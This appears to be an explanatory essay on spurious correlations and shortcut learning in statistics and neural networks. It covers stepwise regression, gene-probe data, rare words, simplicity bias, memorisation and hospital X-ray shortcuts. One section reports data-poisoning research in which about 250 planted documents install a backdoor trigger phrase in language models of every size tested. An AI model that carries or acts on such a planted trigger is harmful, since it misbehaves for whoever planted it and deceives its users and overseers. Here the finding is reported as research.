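Smith (2020), in *The paradox of big data*, tested Calude and Longo's argument on random numbers. Smith filled a table with independent random columns and calculated an outcome from five of them, the "true" variables, plus noise, so the other columns were unrelated to the outcome. Smith then searched for predictors by stepwise regression, which starts with an empty model and repeatedly adds the column that most improves the fit. It stops when no remaining column passes a 5% test, which one unrelated column in 20 passes by chance. Smith used half of the rows for this search and the other half to test the finished model, and repeated the simulation 100,000 times for each setting.

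When the search used 100 rows and 100 candidate columns (five true and 95 irrelevant), 59.9% of the variables in the average model were irrelevant. With 500 candidates, the share rose to about 96%. The average model then had almost 98 variables, and a model with nearly as many variables as rows can reproduce any outcome. Its predictions had a correlation of 1.000 with the outcome on the search rows but only 0.266 on the test rows.

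The next table compares these settings with larger ones. Multiplying Smith's averages gives the numbers of true and irrelevant variables.

| Rows in the search | Candidates (5 true) | True variables selected | Irrelevant variables selected | Correlation on test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 500 | 3.7 | 94 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.63 |
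| 1,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 76 | 0.50 |

The model gets worse as candidates are added and better as rows are added. Smith concludes that the simulations confirm Calude and Longo's argument about large datasets, but they confirm it only for datasets with many columns. An earlier working paper, *The Paradox of Big Data* (2019), says outright that irrelevant variables are harder to fit to the outcome when there are many rows per candidate.

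One passage in the 2020 article seems to contradict this. For 100 irrelevant candidates and no true ones, it reports an average correlation on the search rows of 0.549 with 100 rows and 1.000 with 1,000 rows. The article's table gives 0.164 for 1,000 rows. The figure of 1.000 is for 1,000 candidates and 100 rows, so Smith evidently swapped rows and columns.

Smith also warns that irrelevant variables crowd out true ones. With 100 rows and 100 candidates, the model lacked at least one true variable in 50.2% of runs and at least two in 16.0%. But most of these losses would have happened without the irrelevant variables, mainly because 100 rows were too few to detect the weaker effects. When the five true variables were the only candidates, the procedure selected 4.5 of them on average, compared with 4.3 when there were also 95 irrelevant candidates.

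Those effects were probably weaker than the article says. Its stated settings imply that the five true variables together should have a correlation of about 0.86 with the outcome, but the tables show 0.65. Effects as strong as stated would have been easy to find in 100 rows.

The number of irrelevant variables depends heavily on the 5% threshold, which Smith did not correct for the number of candidates. When all 100 candidates were irrelevant, the average model contained 9.3 variables with 50 rows and 5.2 with 1,000. More rows could not have reduced this much further, because 5% of the irrelevant candidates will pass at any sample size. Under the Bonferroni correction, irrelevant variables would enter the model in only about one run in 20. The stricter threshold would probably exclude around half of the true variables at 100 rows, but hardly any at 1,000.

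Smith attributes the results to data mining in general. Two years earlier, in *Step away from stepwise*, Smith had blamed stepwise regression itself, calling it a poor solution to having too many variables. Uncorrected thresholds would cause trouble in either case, and researchers do use them. Smith's example is a 2018 working paper in which Liu and Tsyvinski estimated 810 coefficients relating bitcoin returns to other variables, such as the share prices of companies that make cardboard boxes. They reported that 63 were significant at the 10% level, fewer than the 81 expected if every relationship were coincidental.

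Smith recommends that experts choose a plausible list of variables before anyone searches the data. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists present research, argues that economists can't avoid some data mining. If they leave out a variable that matters, the others in the model partly stand in for it, and the conclusions will be wrong. Testing a long list of variables against a strict threshold is a reasonable compromise when there are enough rows.

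The 2019 working paper illustrates Smith's objection to held-out data with a simpler simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, the computer picked whichever of 100 random columns best predicted another random column. The correlation between the two columns averaged 0.27 across 100 rows, close to the 0.28 that Fan and colleagues' formula gives for the strongest chance correlation. Across 100 held-out rows the correlation averaged zero, but it passed a 5% test in 530 runs, close to the 500 expected by chance. Testing on held-out rows ruled out the other columns, about 95% of those picked.

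### Twenty-five probes and 90 people

Fan and colleagues' gene-activity data have far more columns than any of Smith's tables. They contain 47,292 features, each a reading from a probe that measures gene activity, for 45 Japanese and 45 Han Chinese participants in HapMap, an international genetics project. Fan and colleagues used the LASSO to select 25 features for predicting the activity of CHRNA6, a gene studied in connection with nicotine addiction, and these gave a correlation of 0.92.

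Fan and colleagues judge the 0.92 by comparing it with the best fit to random noise. They define the maximum spurious correlation, R(s, p), as the highest correlation that any weighted sum of s of the p features achieves with the noise.

Fan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent and s is small, n times the square of R(s, p) behaves like the sum of the s largest of p squared draws from a standard normal distribution. With tens of thousands of features, the second-largest squared draw is nearly as large as the largest, so each added feature improves the fit to noise almost as much as the one before. This approximation breaks down for 25 probes and 90 people, where it would give a squared correlation of nearly 4. They therefore simulated the noise, using the real probe readings and a correction that keeps the correlation below 1.

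| Probes in the model | Correlation with CHRNA6 | Median for noise | Level that noise exceeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the 25-probe discovery appears to be "no better than chance". Only the models with two or three probes beat the 10% level.

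The 25 probes may still be related to CHRNA6. The benchmark is the best fit to noise among all possible sets of 25. The LASSO doesn't look for the best-fitting set, so a model with real predictors can easily fit less well than the benchmark. Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 400 features, four of which had real effects. With 100 rows, their method classified the fit as spurious in 40% to 70% of datasets, depending on how closely the features were related. With 160 rows, it did so in 2.5% to 20%.

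They also tested whether any probe was related to the part of CHRNA6's activity that the model left unexplained. They found a relation so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 1,000 times. The data therefore probably contain real associations, but 90 people are too few to show which 25 of the 47,292 probes have them.

Extra columns can also bring in correlations that are real but unintended. Like the X-ray marker's, these would remain no matter how many rows were added. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* compares a chance correlation to finding two unrelated people who look alike, and an unintended one to bumping into an acquaintance, both of which happen easily in a big city.

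### More false predictors, each of them weaker

Suppose the number of features grows in proportion to the number of rows, all the features are irrelevant, and an analyst applies an uncorrected 5% test to each.

| Rows, and also features | Features that pass the test | Strongest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.043 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 0.0053 |
| 100 million | 5 million | 0.0006 |

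The number of false predictors grows 10,000-fold while the strongest becomes about 70 times weaker. Calude and Longo are right that the larger dataset contains more meaningless correlations, and the statisticians are right that these correlations become negligible. An analyst who reports every correlation that passes the test will report more coincidences as the dataset grows. Ignoring correlations below 0.05 will usually eliminate all of these coincidences, even with 10,000 rows, and a real correlation of 0.1 will stand out more clearly with more data.

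This reassurance applies to patterns taken one at a time. A learner that adds up many weak patterns can still fit noise as the dataset grows. Smith's simulations without true variables include four settings with as many candidates as rows in the search. The model's average correlation with the outcome on those rows was 0.55 at 50 rows, 0.55 at 100, 0.58 at 500 and 0.59 at 1,000. Each false predictor became weaker, but the model included enough of them to compensate.

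Counting combinations explains why. Smith notes that there are 19.4 trillion ways to choose up to ten variables from 100, and 2.66 × 10^23 ways to choose them from 1,000. The second number is about 14 billion times the first, but its logarithm is only about three quarters larger. If each combination counts as one candidate, roughly three quarters more rows would therefore offset the added candidates. Adding rows can easily make up for adding variables as long as the model's size stays fixed.

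Smith's procedure doesn't keep the model's size fixed. When none of the candidates was a true variable, the average model contained about three variables out of 50 candidates and 74 out of 1,000. When the model's size grows in proportion to the number of rows, so does the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of variables, and the chance fit stays about the same. When five of the candidates were true variables, the correlation between predicted and actual values on test rows was 0.48 with 100 rows and 100 candidates and 0.50 with 1,000 of each, while a model with only the true variables could reach about 0.65.

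Candidate patterns can thus multiply much faster than examples without harm, as long as the logarithm of their number grows more slowly than the number of examples. Calude and Longo's worry is justified for learners that add patterns without correction or other restraint as their data grow.

### Rare words and phrases

The calculations so far also assume that a feature varies across much of the table, but many features of text don't. A word may appear in five documents out of 100 million, and only those five give any evidence about how the word relates to the label.

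If two labels are equally common, a meaningless word that appears in five documents has the same label in all of them with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1/16, regardless of the size of the dataset. Among a million such words, about 62,500 would predict a label perfectly whenever they appear in the training data. Each word's Pearson correlation with the label would be only about √(5/n) in a dataset of n documents, or 0.0002 for 100 million documents, because the word is absent from almost all of them. But a learner that relies on such a word will find no counterexample in its training data.

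More data would settle the matter for any particular word. In a collection 100 times as large, it would appear about 500 times, and its apparent link with the label would almost certainly disappear. However, the larger collection would also contain new rare words. Linguists describe this growth with Heaps' law,

V = αL^β,

where L is the length of a text in words, V is the number of different words in it, and α (alpha) and β (beta) are constants that depend on the text. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, fitted the law to six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each with 1.8 to 2.6 billion words. They counted any string of letters between spaces or punctuation marks as a word, including typing errors. The collections contained between 2.8 million and 13.3 million different words, and 40% to 62% of these occurred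 only once. A word that occurs once always matches its label perfectly.

The exponent β was between 0.53 and 0.61, so 100 times as much text contains only about 11 to 17 times as many different words. Growth also tends to slow as texts get longer. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives a typical exponent of 0.8 for texts the length of a novel, and *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of large texts in which the exponent never rose with length in any language. *Sekai2* (2026) reports an exponent of about 0.43 for the video descriptions in a recent AI training dataset, which contain 67,358 different words in a total of about 39 million.

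Distinct words therefore multiply more slowly than examples, but distinct phrases multiply faster than words, especially when the phrases are long. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that, in a collection of Wikipedia articles, 6% of the two-word sequences and 31% of the three-word sequences in the test text had not appeared in the training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) made a similar comparison with the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens. In text that people wrote after the Pile was compiled, 5% of two-token sequences and 98% of ten-token sequences were new. If nearly every long sequence is new, the number of distinct ones grows almost in proportion to the text.

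The Bonferroni correction still works for rare features, but it requires a minimum number of occurrences. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of any false alarm, a word that always appears with the same label must occur at least 26 times to pass. Doubling the number of candidates raises this minimum by only one. However large the dataset is, an analyst who applies the correction has to ignore features that occur less often, including any whose correlation with the label is real.

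A learner that trusts rare words will make few extra mistakes if those words are equally rare in new data. The 62,500 false predictors would appear in at most about 312,500 of 100 million new documents, or 0.3%, and they would predict correctly half the time by luck. Words that never occurred in training are similarly uncommon. Statisticians estimate their share of new text by dividing the number of words that occurred once in the training text by its total length in words. For the English books that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues studied, the estimate is about one word in 2,000, and for their Turkish tweets it is about one in 220.

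Rare phrases affect far more of the test data. At the rate Merrill and colleagues found, a document of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 two-token sequences that appear nowhere in the Pile, and presumably others that appear there only a few times. Almost every long document therefore contains some phrase that predicted correctly in training by chance. The damage depends on how much weight the learner gives such phrases compared with the common words around them.

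How much a spurious correlation hurts accuracy also depends on whether the feature stays rare in the test data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that image networks could learn a link between an artificial pattern and a label from as few as one to three training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but it fell significantly when they added the pattern to every test image.

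## Which patterns neural networks pick up

A dataset can contain a pattern that a learner never uses. Engineers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts with random weights (the numbers that determine the network's predictions) and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, each time to reduce the error on a small batch of training examples. Networks trained this way learn some patterns much sooner than others.

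### Strong and simple features first

The easiest case to calculate is a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every feature and label is +1 or −1, all weights start at zero, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and label. Each step then changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average of

feature × (label − prediction).

At first every prediction is zero, so for balanced data this average is the feature's correlation with the label. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the hospital's marker had a correlation of 0.8 with pneumonia. A column of coin tosses would typically have a correlation of about 0.03, so the marker's weight grows about 25 times as fast.

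The marker's weight stops growing at 0.8 because the model is then off by 0.2 on the 900 images that fit the marker rule and by 1.8 on the 100 exceptions, so the two groups push the weight equally hard in opposite directions. By then, the push on the weight of a real sign of pneumonia that is unrelated to the marker among patients with the same diagnosis is only 36% of what it was at the start. The exceptions account for 90% of the remaining squared error, and a large network can eliminate that error by memorising details peculiar to each of those images.

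A neural network also has to construct its features. Training immediately strengthens a feature that one pixel reveals, but does little to strengthen one that depends on a combination of pixels until the network has begun to compute that combination. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models develop during training, describes experiments in which networks first learned the average differences between classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. Language models likewise first learn how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. The paper mentions another possible explanation, that networks favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that nature or data collection happens to make simple patterns common.

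*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a well-known 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every example. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. All the networks, including larger ones, relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their predictions. The 2026 work reports, however, that networks generally do pick up the photographs if one counts only their strongest components as what they have learned.

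On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that a standard image network's response to the background settled much earlier in training than its response to the bird. They prove, for a simplified network whose behaviour stays nearly linear, that the background comes first if

(strength of background) × (2α − 1) > strength of bird,

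where α is the share of pictures in which the background matches the bird. If 95% match, the background has to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

Whether a network uses a correlation depends on training settings as well as the correlation's strength in the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training methods, SGD and the newer Muon, which learns features more evenly. When a faint misleading pixel was added to pictures of digits, SGD did better because the digit was the stronger feature. When the pixel was made brighter, networks trained with SGD relied on it and Muon did better. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that changing the weights in larger steps made networks rely less on shortcuts across a wide range of datasets.

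### A proof for the XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives a proof that follows the competition between a shortcut and a harder feature step by step. Its artificial examples consist of d digits, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two digits differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither digit alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third digit is the shortcut, which equals the label in most examples and is its opposite in the rest, a share λ. The other d − 3 digits are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

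The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the digits and replaces negative results with zero. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Every training batch consists of new examples.

Margalit Glasgow had shown that such a network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with the shortcut present, after about the same number of examples, the network almost certainly has an accuracy of

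- at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples where the shortcut is right, and
- at most d^(−C) on the exceptions,

where C is a large constant. With many digits, the network is therefore right on nearly all the ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, along with conditions on the network's size and training settings.

The proof divides training into phases.

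1. The third digit correlates with the label by itself, so it gives every neuron a direct push. Very soon each neuron's weight on that digit has the same sign as its output weight.
2. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar percentage rate but from a far smaller base, because its direct push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d.
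3. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most examples, those examples have little error left to correct. The push towards XOR shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the network's output favours the shortcut's answer.

In the last phase, the shortcut's growth is proportional to about e^(−γ) − λ. The first term comes from the ordinary examples and the second from the exceptions, which counteract it. By the end, γ is about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d, and the shortcut keeps growing only if the exceptions are rarer than about 1/log d.

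The coin-toss digits also correlate with the label in each batch by chance, but these correlations change from batch to batch. The proof shows that the weights on these digits stay small compared with the weight on the collection artifact, which is the shortcut the network learns.

Real datasets have a fixed share of exceptions, λ, and for them the proof covers only the first two phases. In simulations with 100 digits, networks eventually learned XOR if λ was large enough, though some neurons still carried the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR component grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. This suggests that a shortcut with a few exceptions delays learning of the harder feature, perhaps for longer than anyone trains the network, but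 does not prevent it.

### When a complicated rule pays off

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will switch features. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, whose expected length is

bits to describe the rule + n × (bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained).

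Suppose a colour rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and a shape rule takes 11,000, but the colour rule leaves 0.4 bits more unexplained per example. The shape rule gives the shorter total description after 10,000/0.4, or 25,000, examples. If the colour rule explained the labels just as well, it would give the shorter total however many examples there were. A chance pattern doesn't shorten the total, because describing it takes about as many bits as it saves.

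Researchers tested the idea by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in pictures where colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In other tests, the clue was a set of watermarks that a network could use only by memorising many separate patterns. Networks then relied on shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when the dataset was large. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, and ordinary photographs don't divide as neatly into separate features.

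### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Networks can also learn patterns that exist only by chance. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned the random label of every training picture. It scored 9.8% on test pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network scored 86%. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

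Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than the networks in the experiment had. A network's success with true labels therefore can't be explained by a limit on the rules it can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network restricted to simple rules would have made many training errors on the random labels.

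The timing fits the account of gradient descent. With random labels, the error hardly fell at first because no feature correlated much with the labels. The network began to fit them only after several passes through the training set. It could do so because each picture kept the same random label on every pass.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still picked up properties of the pictures. This sometimes helped them learn a second task, but sometimes hindered them because their later layers had become too specialised.

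### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how much a learner memorises an example's label as

Pr(the model gives that label after training with the example) − Pr(it does so after training without it).

The average of this quantity over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, so in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it was about 0.90 for the random labels and 0.14 for the true ones.

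Feldman argues that some of this memorisation improves predictions. Photographs of birds include many species and poses, most of them rare, so a training set will contain only one example of many of these subgroups. From one example, a learner can't tell whether the subgroup is common enough to appear again. Memorising the label helps if it is, and does almost no harm if it isn't, because the subgroup will hardly ever recur.

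Fitting examples that are the only ones from their subgroup can substantially reduce error. Suppose there are 50,000 subgroups, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples is wrong about seven percentage points more often.

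This result assumes that every member of a subgroup has the same label, so the learner is memorising a true but rare pattern. Memorising random labels would be worthless. Feldman's argument also extends to a few mislabelled examples, provided each label is more likely right than wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the subject, warns that memorisation may do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that networks can combine rare features they memorised separately.

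A learner that relies on single examples will inevitably rely on some meaningless rare words that match a label by chance. If Feldman's argument is right, relying on single examples can still make the learner more accurate on average.

### How extra parameters can hurt small groups

The ability to memorise can also make a network more likely to rely on a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women pictured than the men. Large networks did worst on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues gave errors on small groups extra weight in training, so that every group counted equally, and then varied the size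 of the model.

| Data | Best worst-group accuracy of a small model | Worst-group accuracy of large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74% | under 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73% | 58% at best |
| Artificial data | 71.5% | about 45% |

The large models had better average accuracy and fitted every training example, but they fitted the examples from small groups by memorising them.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a toy model. Each example has a core feature, which equals the label plus noise, and a spurious feature, which equals an attribute (such as the background) plus noise. The attribute matches the label in nearly every example. Each example also has N features of pure noise, which together nearly identify it. When N is large, the learner can use these noise features to correct its answer on one training example with almost no effect on its answers to the others.

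Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training ends up close to the one with the smallest total squared weight. Each memorised example adds to that total, so the model ends up using whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise. The smallest case that the theorem covers has about 200,000 examples, of which 100 are exceptions to the shortcut. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise about 100 examples. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise roughly 32,000, because noise makes that feature wrong in about 16% of cases.

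They prove that under these conditions a large enough model has a worst-group accuracy of at most a third. Without the noise features, the model can't memorise. Relying on the shortcut would then leave large errors on the heavily weighted exceptions, so the model uses the core feature. Its worst-group accuracy is then above three quarters.

Two other results support this explanation. When all groups in the artificial data were equally large, the large models had better worst-group accuracy than the small ones. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the pictures reached 85% worst-group accuracy, because discarding most of the common examples made the core feature easier to use.

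In the experiments, increasing model size reduced worst-group accuracy only when training gave small groups extra weight. In ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor for both small and large models, so the experiments don't show that enlarging an ordinarily trained network makes it rely more on shortcuts.

### Text that appears once

The networks that fitted random labels were trained on each picture many times, but early large language models mostly went through their training text once, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). With new data in every batch, a pattern that arose by chance in one batch was not reinforced by the next.

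Training repeatedly on the same data makes a chance correlation behave more like a collection artifact. Suppose each batch pushes a feature's weight by one unit, ignoring the way pushes weaken as errors shrink. An artifact pushes the weight in the same direction every time, so a million different batches move it a million units. A chance correlation pushes it up or down at random, so the pushes mostly cancel, leaving about √1,000,000, or 1,000 units. If training instead goes through the same 1,000 batches 1,000 times, the artifact still moves the weight a million units. The chance correlation moves it about √1,000, or 32 units, in each pass, always in the same direction, for a total of about 32,000.

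Few models are trained without any repeated text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that even the Pythia language models trained on text without near-duplicates went through it about 1.45 times. Developers now repeat more because, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), they have exhausted the high-quality public text. Microsoft's Phi-4 developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

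Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition with language models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. In a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes, or about ten when the training run was long for the model's size. Compared with training on the same amount of new text, the extra error grew roughly in proportion to

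(R − 1) × N/U,

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. A larger model therefore tolerates less repetition of the same text. In a separate experiment with a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages also made predictions worse.

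These results measure error on new text, and *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) points out that such error doesn't by itself distinguish memorisation from other problems. More direct evidence comes from studies of how often models reproduce their training text word for word. *Merlin* (2026) summarises two. In one, removing duplicate passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. In the other, memorisation rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Larger models also memorise after fewer repetitions, according to research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025).

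Training for a single pass over the data protects a model from most chance correlations, and a second pass over a large dataset weakens that protection only a little.

### A fixed number of planted documents

Neural networks can pick up a rare association from a large dataset if it is consistent. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues reported experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a model's training text to change its behaviour. They used the documents to create a "backdoor", a phrase that makes the model misbehave. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains that earlier work had assumed an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, but as few as 250 documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Davies and Gal (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant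 Number of Poison Samples* that the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up less than a twentieth as large a share of its text.

The additional clean text did not weaken the association, probably because it contained no counterexamples. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, every occurrence reinforces the same association, however much other text there is. More text would weaken the association only if the phrase also appeared there in ordinary contexts.

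When all 250 documents containing a phrase have the same label, the cause is almost certainly something other than chance, such as an attacker, a shared template or a real regularity of the language. If coin tosses decided the labels, the probability that all 250 would agree would be 2 × (1/2)^250 = 2^(−249), or about one in 10^75. Even with a trillion such phrases, the probability that any of them would have 250 matching labels would be about one in 10^63.

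## Whether adding, balancing or filtering data removes shortcuts

A network that relies on a collection artifact has learned a real pattern in its training data, so the obvious remedy is to change the data rather than collect more in the same way. Developers can add data from other sources, balance how often a feature appears with each label, or filter the examples they already have.

### Adding a second hospital

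In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data makes a network more reliable. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on images from that hospital and a second one. They then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, divided into sick and healthy patients at each, and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of these four groups the network handled worst. The network trained on two hospitals scored lower in 47 of the 108 settings, even though it had the advantage of having seen images from both.

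Their explanation is that merging creates a correlation that neither collection contains. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% of those in another. Within either collection, signs of where an image came from don't help predict who is sick. In the merged data, an image from the first collection is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second. Such signs are everywhere in the images, as Zech and colleagues had found. A network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image identified the correct collection out of four 73% of the time.

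To check whether the networks used this correlation, Compton and colleagues separated the patients whom a hospital shortcut would classify correctly (the sick at the hospital with more disease and the healthy at the other) from those it would misclassify. In 37 of the 47 settings where adding data did harm, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second. This is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut, but it may not be the only cause of the harm. The harm tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate, and a lower overall rate also makes a network less likely to diagnose the disease in patients from either hospital.

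Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks recognise an enlarged heart but rarely helped them recognise pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital a more useful clue. None of these networks was reliable for every group, and the median worst-group accuracy was 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia.

They then balanced the merged data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both had the same disease rate. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding data had done harm, but the balanced pair beat a single hospital in only 33 of them. In the 61 settings where adding data had not done harm, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it threw data away. The next table gives the share of all settings in which two hospitals did worse than one, with and without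 an adjustment that kept the number of training images the same.

| Training data from two hospitals | All available images | Same number of images as one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Merged as they were | 43% | 51% |
| Merged and balanced | 27% | 16% |

For a fixed number of images, balanced data from two hospitals usually worked better than data from one. Balancing also raises the overall disease rate, so its success doesn't show how much of the original harm came from the shortcut. Even in theory, balancing can fail, because equal disease rates remove the overall link between hospital and disease but can leave a link among images that look alike.

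### When another source breaks a shortcut

A second source can also remove a correlation. The table below uses invented numbers to show one merge of each kind. Hospitals A and B each print their own border on every image, and A has more disease. Hospital C puts a corner marker mostly on images of sick patients. Hospital D uses the same marker in its screening clinic, where most patients are healthy.

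| Data | Feature | Sick patients with it | Healthy patients with it | Correlation with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A's border | 400 of 400 | 600 of 600 | none |
| B alone | A's border | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | none |
| A and B merged | A's border | 400 of 500 | 600 of 1,500 | 0.35 |
| C alone | corner marker | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.8 |
| D alone | corner marker | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | −0.8 |
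| C and D merged | corner marker | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0 |

The second merge works because the marker is associated with opposite labels at the two hospitals, but it doesn't remove the shortcut completely. A network that recognises the hospital can still use the rule "marker at C, or no marker at D", which is right for 90% of the merged images. That rule combines two features, so a network will probably learn it later than it would have learned the marker alone.

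Developers train robots on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes gathered separately by many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on it in a simulated scene. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

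They explain this with a calculation about two equally large sources that share no camera viewpoints or tasks. Within each source, viewpoint and task are independent.

1. The viewpoint reveals which source a recording comes from, and this is all it reveals about the task. It therefore gives exactly one bit of information about the task.
2. Let C be the sum of four entropies, those of the viewpoints and of the tasks within each source. (Entropy measures variety in bits. Four equally common tasks have an entropy of 2.)
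3. Across the merged data, the average of the viewpoint's entropy and the task's entropy is 1 + C/4.
4. Dividing the shared bit by this average gives a correlation measure of 4/(C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one task per source, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four of each, the measure falls to a third. Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each source weakens the shortcut, and their simulations support this. But however varied each source is, the viewpoint still identifies the source and provides one bit of information. Only overlap between the sources can reduce this information.

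Their experiment with a real robot arm created such an overlap. At first, one camera recorded only demonstrations with one object, and a second camera recorded only demonstrations with another. After training, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials when asked for one object while viewing the scene from the other object's camera, and it often carried out the task that went with that viewpoint instead. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour, although the new recordings never showed the two original objects from the missing viewpoints. Generating the missing views by computer also raised success, to 55%.

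More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulation where the number of viewpoints increased from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint, success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

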